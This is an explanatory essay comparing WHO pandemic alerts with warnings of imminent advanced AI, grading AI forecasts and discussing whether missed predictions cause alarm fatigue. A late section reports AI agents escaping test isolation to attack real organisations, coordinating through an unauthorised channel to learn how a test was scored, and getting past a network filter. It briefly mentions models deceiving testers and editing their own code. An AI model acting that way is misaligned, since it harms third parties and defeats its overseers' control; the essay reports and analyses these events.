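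An intermediate alert level would probably have helped in June 2014, when officials saw no useful option between quiet diplomacy and a "hostile act". It would also make being wrong less damaging, since few people would launch an inquiry over an amber warning that came to nothing. But officials might use it to put off the harder decision, and governments might learn to ignore anything below red.

After Ebola, the WHO sometimes acted faster. In February 2016 Chan declared a PHEIC over a cluster of birth defects that doctors suspected the Zika virus was causing, before researchers had proved the link. By then the complaints about her response to H1N1 were six years old, and her most recent critics had accused her of waiting too long over Ebola. But the WHO was slow again when Ebola broke out in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. The Emergency Committee declined three times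 to recommend a declaration, and the WHO made one only in July 2019, almost a year after the outbreak began.

### COVID-19 and the word "pandemic"

The WHO learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Its Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but could not agree on whether the outbreak was a PHEIC. Several members thought it was too early because there were few cases outside China, and they complained that the system offered only a yes or a no. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who had succeeded Chan in 2017, did not declare one. The committee met again a week later, and he declared a PHEIC on 30 January, when there were 98 known cases and no deaths outside China.

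In 2021 an independent panel led by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, president of Liberia during the Ebola epidemic, concluded that the WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January 2020. The delay was therefore about eight days, compared with months in 2014. The panel was much more critical of how most governments then waited through February to see what would happen, and called it a lost month.

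Alarm fatigue among governments is only one possible explanation for the lost month. The WHO had declared five earlier PHEICs, starting with H1N1, and none had brought mass deaths to rich countries. Broberg (2020), in *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)*, noted that people had criticised the 2009 declaration for causing unnecessary fear and that several states had not complied with the WHO's recommendations. But he attributed weak compliance with the IHR in general to other causes: some countries lack the means to follow the rules, others fear losing trade and tourism if they report an outbreak, and many impose their own restrictions whatever the WHO advises. European and American officials had also seen Asian countries contain SARS in 2003, so they could have believed the WHO's warning and still expected the virus to stay far away.

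On 11 March 2020, nearly six weeks after declaring a PHEIC, Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic for the first time. By then there were about 118,000 cases in 114 countries. The word had no legal effect. A WHO spokesman had said in February that the organisation no longer used the old phases and had no official category called a pandemic. The PHEIC, the WHO's highest formal alarm, had been in force since January, but many governments and newspapers treated 11 March as the day the emergency began.

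Tedros said the word "pandemic" needed care because it could cause unreasonable fear or make people accept that the fight was over. The first concern may well owe something to 2009, after which the WHO faced years of criticism for using the same word about a mild virus. The second was specific to 2020, when many countries had only influenza plans, and Britain's assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic virus from spreading. If governments heard "pandemic" and followed those plans, they might stop trying to contain the virus while they still had a chance.

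Whatever his main motive, the delay confused people. The WHO had removed the official function of the word "pandemic" in 2013 without giving the public another word to listen for, and the phrase "public health emergency of international concern" was unlikely to make people change their plans.

### The "pandemic emergency" of 2024

Member states gave the word a legal meaning on 1 June 2024, when they adopted amendments to the IHR. These created a "pandemic emergency", a new level above the ordinary PHEIC. To declare one, the Director-General must find that an infectious disease meets four conditions:

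- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or there is a high risk that it will.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or there is a high risk that it will.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or there is a high risk that it will.
- It requires rapid, fair and stronger international action, involving the whole of government and society.

The amendments took effect in September 2025, but not for the United States, which had rejected them that July.

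This definition answers much of the criticism from 2009 because it requires more than geographical spread. H1N1 would have met the first condition, but by the autumn of 2009 it would probably not have met the second and third, since most health systems were coping and daily life was largely undisturbed. In late April, however, when the first reports came from Mexico, an honest official might well have found a "high risk" of all of them. The WHO could therefore still declare a pandemic emergency over a virus that turns out to be mild, and no definition can prevent that without forcing it to wait until hospitals are full.

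| Criticism | What changed | How far it answers the criticism |
|---|---|---|
| 2009: phase 6 measured spread but not severity | Separate severity assessment for influenza; broader conditions for a pandemic emergency | Largely |
| 2009: a WHO phase set off national plans automatically | Since 2013 each country assesses its own risk | Yes, if governments rewrite their plans and contracts |
| 2009: the WHO kept its advisers' names secret | It now publishes the members of its Emergency Committees | Yes |
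| 2009: nobody had agreed what "pandemic" meant | The IHR define a pandemic emergency | Largely |
| 2014: there was no step below a full PHEIC | States added a level above it instead | No |
| 2014: officials feared offending governments | The Director-General still decides, and depends on the same governments for money | No |

Negotiators considered adding an early alert below the PHEIC but left it out of the final text. The new rules are therefore better suited to explaining a major alert than to issuing a lower-level one early, which West Africa needed in 2014.

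### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

After Ebola, the WHO rebuilt much of what it had lost in 2013. In 2016 it merged its outbreak and humanitarian work into one emergencies programme, which was working in 87 countries by 2024. *Crucial WHO Health Emergency Response Faces Budget Cut of 25%* (Cullinan, 2025) reports that in February 2025 the programme's managers were preparing to cut as much as a quarter of their spending. The immediate cause was that the United States, which provided about 25% of the programme's core money and 20% of its funds for emergency appeals, had stopped new payments and frozen money it had already promised. The contingency fund for sudden outbreaks held only $22 million, little more than a fifth of its original target.

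On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. His order cited the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, the political influence of its member states, and what he considered unfairly high American payments. Argentina announced that it would leave too, complaining about the WHO's advice during the pandemic. Several European governments were cutting foreign aid at the same time, in some cases to pay for defence.

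In May 2025 the remaining members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, 21% less than the WHO had first proposed. They also agreed to raise their dues by 20%, four times the increase they had refused after Ebola. The increase did not fill the gap, and in late 2025 the WHO expected to lose almost a quarter of its posts by mid-2026.

These cuts were partly a backlash against the WHO's handling of COVID-19. The United States mainly complained that the WHO had believed China for too long and warned the world too late. Argentina's government objected to long lockdowns, which is closer to the earlier charge that the WHO overreacted to H1N1, but COVID-19 was clearly not a false alarm. The WHO lost money and staff after a mild pandemic and again after one that killed millions, so it is harder to blame the first round of cuts on the mildness of H1N1.

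## Warnings of imminent advanced AI and how they have turned out

The WHO raised its alarms under written criteria, so critics could check whether the virus had met them. Warnings that advanced AI is close have no agreed criteria. Company heads give them in interviews, researchers in open letters, and forecasters in blog posts. They may be warning of a program that writes most of a company's code, or of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Some of these people also have something to sell. An AI company head's prediction that software will soon do most programming may serve as both a warning to programmers and an advertisement to investors.

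A fair record has to include what each person claimed would happen, by when, and with what probability. As of early October 2026, the warnings fall into four groups: those that never had a date, those whose date passed without the predicted event, those whose date is still to come, and those that have come true at least in part.

### Warnings without a date

In February 2019 the AI laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, but did not release the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such programs to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI gave no date or probability, and said it was not sure that withholding the full model was right. Dario Amodei and Miles Brundage, who later made some of the best-known predictions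 with dates, each worked on the announcement or its update that May.

OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2 immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it cautioned that it could not know of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI knew of no one who had done so. Readers rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest model, so the last release seemed to add little risk.

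The warning did not come true for GPT-2. But OpenAI was also worried about later models, and wrote in August 2019 that the problems would "grow, rather than diminish". That was partly right, since in May 2024 the company reported that it had shut down five covert influence campaigns that were using its models, none of which had reached a large audience. The precaution delayed GPT-2's full release by nine months, which is short enough that even a small chance of serious misuse would have justified it.

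The pause letter of March 2023 also contained no forecast. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published it a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, and thousands of people signed it. They asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked whether society should risk losing control of civilisation. No laboratory stopped because of the letter, and companies have since released many stronger models without a catastrophe. One can fairly argue that the signatories set their threshold too low, but they proposed the pause as a precaution and did not predict that the next model would cause a disaster.

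Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories gave no date or probability, so nobody can show that the statement has failed, and outsiders can't use it to judge the people who signed it.

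In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that he, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award in computing, had all revised their estimates of when AI would reach human-level ability, which researchers had previously thought was decades or even centuries away. Hinton said in May 2023 that AI smarter than people might be 5 to 20 years off, so his forecast cannot be proved wrong before 2043.

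### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and now heads Anthropic, made a prediction that was much easier to check. In March 2025 he said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code in "three to six months" and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. The transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, shows that he expected programmers to keep deciding what the software should do. He gave no probability for either date.

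The first deadline passed in September 2025. If Amodei meant all the world's software, his prediction clearly failed, so the fairest test is Anthropic itself, which had every reason to use its own Claude models. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, checked the claim about seven months after he made it. The most useful measure is merged code, the lines that engineers accept into a shared code base. Redwood's analysis estimated that AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged code on average, though a few teams had reached 90%.

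Amodei had meanwhile said that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and journalists reported that answer. When his interviewer asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he said it was true "on many teams" but not uniformly.

In January, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, as saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. But Anthropic's own measurement for May, published in June, was "over 80%". The two figures may have counted different things, but the official one is safer to use, and it supports Redwood's advice not to rely on offhand remarks by the company's staff.

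| Date | AI's share of Anthropic's code | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits, merged code | Anthropic, in June 2026 |
| September 2025 | "70, 80, 90%" | Amodei |
| October 2025 | About 50%, merged code | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | "Pretty much 100%" | Cherny |
| May 2026 | Over 80%, merged code | Anthropic |

Amodei therefore missed his date, but the change he predicted largely happened at his own company within about 14 months. A technology blogger had saved the prediction for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but decided in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that Amodei had been wrong mainly because his remarks were too simple. A researcher at Redwood Research was less forgiving. He treated the prediction as a 65% chance that the change would happen within six months, and calculated that his own doubts had scored him "a little over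 1 bit" of credit, meaning that he had thought the actual outcome a little more than twice as likely as Amodei had.

The share of code written by AI is also a weak measure of how much AI can do, because AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would otherwise have written. Redwood's researcher guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of code, engineers would get less than twice as much done. He was more troubled by Amodei's reluctance to admit that his prediction was wrong than by the error itself, since Anthropic wants governments to trust its warnings about danger.

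### Other missed dates

Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, collected dozens of forecasts and graded those that had come due. Most of those had predicted more progress than occurred. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human within a year, which Taylor graded as mostly false. One forecaster expected a score of 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but the best model she found had scored 37.2%. The sceptic Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no system would manage more than four tasks on a list he and Brundage had drawn up.

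Taylor warned that her sample was biased, because people who expect AI to be impressive soon are more likely to make striking predictions about it. She had underestimated AI progress herself in 2023, when she doubted that a model would solve a certain kind of word puzzle by 2025. She later marked that forecast as wrong.

Only one of the missed predictions in her collection was a warning of physical harm. In 2025 Brundage, who had by then left OpenAI, asked when AI would be able to cause hundreds of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and answered that it "seems to be this year". Taylor graded this as likely false because she saw no strong sign of it. But he had predicted a capability, which can exist for some time before anyone does harm with it. In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "critical" level for cyberattacks, so Brundage may have been about a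 year early.

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (July 2023), Amodei warned that AI could help people carry out biological attacks. According to Fox News, he said that extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that AI would fill in the steps many would-be attackers were missing. That period ended in July 2026, and no biological attack carried out with AI's help is publicly known.

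Developers now treat the danger as real. By early 2026 OpenAI had raised its rating of its models' biological capability to "High", and Anthropic had moved to the safety level it reserves for models that might help an unskilled person do what now takes a doctorate in virology. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons. These are the companies' own judgements, and no published laboratory trial has yet tested how much the models of 2026 help novices. The warning has partly come true, in that the people best placed to test for the capability no longer rule it out.

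### Predictions that have not come due

In March 2025 Anthropic advised the US government to expect "powerful AI", defined as systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as a person does, work alone for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment. On its website Anthropic wrote "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", but in the formal submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". If no such system exists by the summer of 2027, the website's prediction will be wrong, but the submission's would be hard to prove wrong because it says only "could". People tend to remember the date or the number and forget the "could", as they did when British officials warned that H1N1 could cause 65,000 deaths.

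Amodei gave a third version that month in a talk to the Council on Foreign Relations. He expected systems as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in two, three or "maybe four years", with "70 or 80 percent confidence", but added that progress might stop and people might spend ten years laughing at him. This version is the best of the three because it includes a probability. The predicted dates run from March 2027 to March 2029.

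The evidence so far is mixed. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with computer-checked proofs, so expert-level work in one discipline no longer sounds far-fetched. Nobody has shown that AI can match the best people in most disciplines, which is a much larger claim.

Other predicted dates are approaching. According to Taylor, Musk said in 2025 that "digital superintelligence", which he defined as AI smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and otherwise "next year for sure". That deadline is three months away, and no system fits his definition. He has now given two deadlines in a row, each about a year ahead. Amodei has made similar short-term predictions about programming. At Davos in January 2026, he said AI might handle most software engineering in six to twelve months, according to Fortune. OpenAI's chief executive,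 Sam Altman, predicted that AGI will "probably" arrive during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

Redwood Research's post contains the graver warning that AI systems with goals their makers did not intend have about a 20% chance of taking over the world within ten years. Even if that estimate is right, there will most likely be no takeover by 2035. A 20% risk would still justify expensive precautions under the cost-loss rule.

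### AI 2027

The most detailed warning is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, a fictional company automates programming in early 2027 and uses the result to speed up its own research. By the end of that year, AI far exceeds human ability. In one of the two endings, AI wipes out humanity by 2030.

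Kokotajlo had some credibility as a forecaster. In 2021 he wrote a similar account of the years up to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praised as almost entirely right. The post listed three errors. Two were events that happened sooner than he expected, including AI's first win over people at the board game Diplomacy, and the third was a predicted rise in AI-written propaganda that had not happened. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, was not a neutral judge, because he helped to write *AI 2027*.

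The title of *AI 2027* misled many readers about how confident its authors were. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, explained that the story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. By publication, the authors' rough median for AI that outperforms the best programmers was 2028, and Lifland's was 2030. Lifland also acknowledged that such a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, a weakness that Britain's reasonable worst case shared.

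AI Futures Project has graded its own predictions twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared how fast each quantity had moved with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and found that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

| Quantity | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
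| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The mean of the individual predictions was 75% and the median 84%, but seven of the fifteen were about computing power, so the authors reasonably averaged by category instead, which gave them a lower score. The score for the length of programming tasks that AI can complete was either 1.04 or 0.66, because the graph they originally published contained an error. They also had to lower their estimate of how much AI had been speeding up programmers when they wrote the story.

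The story's rapid phase starts in January 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, reaching that phase would take 32 months, until the end of 2027. The authors also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so they moved the start to mid-2028.

In July 2026 they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, and in August AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%. This may overstate the improvement, because the authors had dropped their predictions of mid-2025 benchmark scores from the calculation, including the one for the programming test that had gone so badly. Dropping them was sensible, since those deadlines had passed, but it means the two results are not strictly comparable.

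They also reported some clear misses. In the story, China's government merges the country's AI projects and gives them priority for computing power by mid-2026, which has not happened. The leading company in the story can also protect itself against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, but they thought that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was yet secure against its own AI agents. Their worst error was predicting that public attention would rise, as the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase.

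### Forecasts that moved both ways

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have moved their dates for advanced AI both later and earlier. If they had only ever postponed them, one could reasonably suspect that they would always do so. They moved their dates later during 2025. Then, in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. Lifland moved his date earlier by a similar amount, and in August both moved their dates slightly earlier again.

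Their simplest model shows how much the date depends on figures that nobody knows well. Suppose AI makes programmers *u* times as fast today, that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of *U*, and that the quantity *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months. The remaining time in months is then

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo puts *u* at 2, *U* at 20 and *d* at 5 months. For *u* − 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so counting from August 2026 gives the spring of 2028. But Anthropic's employees estimated in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as fast, and starting from that figure gives September 2027. A study by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found speed-ups as low as 1.04, though METR thought its method understated them. Starting from 1.04 gives the spring of 2030. The whole range is plausible, because employees of an AI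 company probably exaggerate and an earlier METR trial had found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

The August forecasts also now apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically possible. This condition makes them easier to interpret but harder to prove wrong, because if advanced AI arrives late, the forecasters could attribute the delay to regulation or to a company's decision to slow down.

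By contrast, the date for "weakly general AI" on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, to August 2028. The question requires a single system that can pass a demanding conversation test, do well at school mathematics, resolve ambiguous sentences and learn an old video game quickly. These abilities are modest by the standards of 2026, and one condition refers to a prize that no longer exists, so the date may partly reflect doubt about when anyone will run the tests. The forecasters gave October 2032 for a more demanding "general AI system".

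Forecasters in general have erred in both directions. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, participants expected a best score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual best was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, thought the overestimated benchmark scores should not change the views of forecasters as a whole by much.

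Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that progress had gone about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is impressively small for a technology that people once thought was centuries away, but it is too wide for judging his prediction about code, which he had dated to within three months.

### Longer tasks

METR's measurements are the strongest evidence that the warnings had a basis. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then work out the task length at which a model succeeds in half its attempts. This "time horizon" rose from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, about three and a half hours for GPT-5 that August, and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

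In 2025 the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and by METR's measure they could do so several months early. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research underestimated the pace. He expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days, but later estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

A model with a twelve-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length and succeeds four times out of five only on much shorter ones, so the figure does not mean it can replace an employee for twelve hours. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, which much office work lacks. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. It tested Claude Mythos Preview that month but could say only that the model's horizon was at least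 16 hours, because it has too few longer tasks to measure anything beyond that reliably. These figures therefore cannot show whether progress has sped up or slowed down since the spring of 2026.

The main warnings stood as follows in early October 2026.

| Group | Warning | Date or condition | Stated probability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never dated | OpenAI on misuse of GPT-2 and its successors, 2019 | None | None | No strong evidence of misuse of GPT-2 by November 2019; some misuse of later models |
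| Never dated | Pause letter, March 2023 | Models stronger than GPT-4 | None | Many released, no catastrophe |
| Never dated | Extinction statement, May 2023 | None | None | Nothing to check yet |
| Missed | Musk: AI smarter than any single human, 2024 | End of 2025 | "Probably" | Mostly false |
| Missed | Brundage: capability for a very serious incident, 2025 | End of 2025 | None | Likely false by that date |
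| Missed, later fulfilled in part | Amodei: AI writes 90% of code, March 2025 | June to September 2025 | None | Over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 |
| Pending | Anthropic: powerful AI, March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None | Open |
| Pending | Amodei: AI equal to Nobel Prize winners, March 2025 | March 2027 to March 2029 | 70–80% | Open |
| Pending | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | End of 2027 | Medians of 2028 or later | 70–90% of the predicted pace |
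| Fulfilled in part | Amodei: AI help with biological attacks, July 2023 | July 2025 to July 2026 | "Substantial risk" | Developers have added safeguards; no known attack |
| Fulfilled | Schrittwieser: a full day's work, 2025 | Mid-2026 | None | Reached by February 2026, at 50% reliability |

### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the outside world. According to OpenAI's August 2026 incident report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

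METR investigated independently and published its findings the same month. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

On 30 July Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations since April, during tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. In September OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

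The incidents support the fear in the pause letter that AI developers could not reliably control what they were building. They also fit a prediction in *AI 2027* that training AI to program and browse the web would make it a good hacker, although *AI 2027*'s own grading of that prediction in early 2026 still found it unclear how good AI was at hacking without human help. Amodei had told the Council on Foreign Relations that developers do not truly know what a model can do until a million people are using it. In these cases, the developers were surprised earlier, while still training or testing their models.

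The break-ins occurred during tests of hacking, so a sceptic can argue that the agents were doing roughly what people had asked of them, but in the wrong place. On this view, the laboratories failed to contain the agents properly, which is an ordinary engineering failure with a known remedy. This describes Anthropic's misconfigured tests well. It is less convincing for the July attack, because hundreds of agents worked together through a channel that OpenAI had not provided, and OpenAI took a week to find out.

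METR found no sign that the agents were mainly seeking power or freedom from human control. They seem to have pursued a narrow goal by means nobody had approved, a behavior AI safety researchers had warned about for years. This makes warnings about loss of control more credible, but it is weak evidence for warnings of extinction, because an agent that breaks into a company to learn about a test is still very far from one that could defeat every human effort to stop it.

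The incidents do not support the warnings about biological weapons, and none caused close to the hundreds of deaths or billions of dollars in damage that Brundage had in mind.

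## Whether unfulfilled AI warnings could discredit preparation

Some warnings about AI have already proved wrong about timing, and others will. If the danger is real but arrives later than predicted, people may remember the missed dates and ignore a correct warning. The first predicted dates passed only in 2025, so any alarm fatigue over AI would be at an early stage.

### The case for expecting a backlash

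People who took the danger of AI seriously raised this worry in 2023, within months of the pause letter. If AI that could threaten humanity is more than ten years away, then by 2028 the public will have used helpful AI for years, suffered some ordinary harms from it and seen no catastrophe. The warnings of 2023 will look silly, and politicians who repeated them will be embarrassed. Yet the real danger may only then be getting close, and governments will need support for expensive measures.

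Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so nobody would dismiss the whole subject as a fad. They have been right so far. But if most people benefit from AI, each improvement could also reassure them that AI is harmless.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argued that "doomers", a mocking word for people who fear that AI will destroy humanity, gave AI companies free publicity by insisting that AGI was near. He said this made the companies rich and convinced the American government that it could not do without their products. He feared "a boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive". Most of his complaint, however, is the opposite of alarm fatigue, because it concerns officials who believed the warnings too readily. He also wants society to prepare, and thinks that even 10 to 20 years would not be long.

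Some critics compare AI warnings to earlier predictions of catastrophe that failed. Big Think's *Fear of AI is this century’s overpopulation scare* (2023) likened AI pessimists to Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who predicted mass famines in 1968, and asked them to name a date by which they would admit they were wrong. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) added nuclear war, pollution and global warming to the list, though it accepted that each prediction needs its own evaluation. Such lists are weak evidence about extinction, because nobody would survive to record a prediction of it that came true. They also don't show that people have always expected new technology to end the world. Palladium found no such fear during the Industrial Revolution, and Victorians who worried about railways feared the motion might drive passengers mad.

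Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who themselves warn about AI, argue that early alarms can discredit later ones even if no forecaster has named a date. *The Lemoine Effect*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for saying that one of the company's AI models was sentient. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the most easily alarmed person always raises an alarm first, when the technology is still too weak to justify it. They think people are right to dismiss that first alarm, but then keep dismissing the concern even as the technology improves.

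The theory fits claims of machine consciousness fairly well, but it fits hacking less well. Earlier models had deceived their testers or edited their own code in small ways, and few people outside the field cared. That did not stop people from reacting to a more serious incident. The American debate over regulation intensified when AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had attacked real organisations, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026).

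### What officials said in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users were disappointed. Two days later David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. The full post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted, is more careful than that quotation. Read alone, the quotation seems to show an official using missed predictions to dismiss future ones.

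Sacks attacked one scenario, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals far behind and becomes a "godlike superintelligence". He observed that the leading models instead performed about equally well and kept overtaking one another, though he added that this could change. He named no forecast whose date had passed and no bill that he opposed. The closest he came to discussing regulation was to express a fear that government and companies might together turn "Trust & Safety" work into censorship.

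He had a point about the rivalry, since the leading company's advantage was much smaller than *AI 2027* had predicted. But that story put its rapid phase in 2027, so events in August 2025 could not refute that prediction. GPT-5 also fell exactly on METR's trend for the length of tasks AI can complete, as Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out that month.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, was less careful, writing that the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". This cry-wolf argument was premature, because hardly any forecaster had expected AGI by the summer of 2025.

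The administration's policy predates both statements, so neither can explain it. Three days after taking office in January 2025, Trump signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. That was before GPT-5's disappointing release and Amodei's prediction about code. These unmet expectations later gave officials a new argument for a position they already held.

### When a false alarm is no mistake

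The usual reply to the charge of crying wolf is that a good lookout should raise many false alarms. Under the cost-loss rule, if losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as running up the hill for nothing, the villagers should accept up to 99 false alarms for each wolf. Most people who warn about AI also seem to believe what they say, unlike the boy in the fable, who lied.

In a modern version of the fable, the boy cries that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers find no wolf and call him an alarmist. They stop coming, and on the third day the wolf eats them. The boy had never claimed that a wolf was there, and if his estimates were good, the villagers would find no wolf 19 times out of 20.

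This defence gets weaker each time no wolf comes, even though the boy could go on saying "5%" for ever. If 5% was the right probability each time and the occasions were independent, the chance of seeing no wolf in 59 warnings would be just under 5%, so by then the villagers would have good reason to doubt him. Nobody has given anything like 59 separate AI warnings of the same kind with a probability attached.

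A second difficulty is that the boy and the villagers may stand to lose different amounts. Suppose the boy would lose a hundred times as much to a wolf as to a false alarm, while a neighbour with few sheep would lose only ten times as much. The boy should warn when the chance of a wolf is above 1%, but the neighbour should come only when it is above 10%. A researcher thinking about human extinction and a minister thinking about next year's economy are in a similar position. Both can behave sensibly even if the researcher gives a warning and nobody acts on it. It helps if the researcher states the probability, because the minister can then apply a different threshold without concluding that the researcher is a liar.

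Some warnings also go unfulfilled because people acted on them. Before 2000, programmers spent more than a decade correcting software that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary. An AI laboratory that delays a dangerous model will also have trouble showing what it prevented.

### Risks that grow with each step

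Scott Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, published in Astral Codex Ten, describes a patient who wants to take an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander thinks people make the same mistake when they argue that the next AI model will be harmless because the last few were.

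An unfulfilled warning can make the next one more credible. Suppose that one of the next ten models will be the first dangerous one, and that each is equally likely to be it. The first model carries a 10% risk. If five models prove safe, the dangerous one must be among the other five, so the sixth carries a 20% risk. If there is also an even chance that none of the ten is dangerous, the risk still rises, but only from 5% for the first model to 6.7% for the sixth.

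The result depends on the assumption that danger increases with capability. Alexander contrasts the drug with someone who predicts a dictatorship before every election. The risk of dictatorship doesn't rise with each election, so her failed predictions should count against her. Influenza pandemics resemble the elections more than the drug, because a year without one does little to raise the risk for the next. Sceptics can reasonably doubt that AI resembles the drug, because developers may get better at controlling their models as they build stronger ones. A run of safe models would then be evidence of safety.

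### How much trust a miss should cost

A listener who is undecided between two forecasters can work out how far to lower their trust. If one gave the event a probability of *p* and the other gave it *q*, and the event does not happen, the odds that the first forecaster is the better guide should be multiplied by

(1 − p) / (1 − q).

Warnings that give a low probability lose little credibility when the event doesn't happen. In the earlier example of five failed warnings, a listener who starts out evenly split between a 10% risk and a 1% risk should still put a probability of about 38% on the 10% estimate after five misses. Confident warnings lose far more. Suppose one forecaster says 90% and a rival says 10%, and the listener thinks them equally reliable. After a single miss, the listener should put a probability of only 10% on the confident forecaster's estimate, because that outcome was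 nine times as likely under the rival's.

| Probability the forecaster gave | Trust left after one miss | Trust left after three misses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47% | 41% |
| 50% | 36% | 15% |
| 75% | 22% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.1% |

*The listener starts at 50%, and the rival says 10% each time. The three events are independent.*

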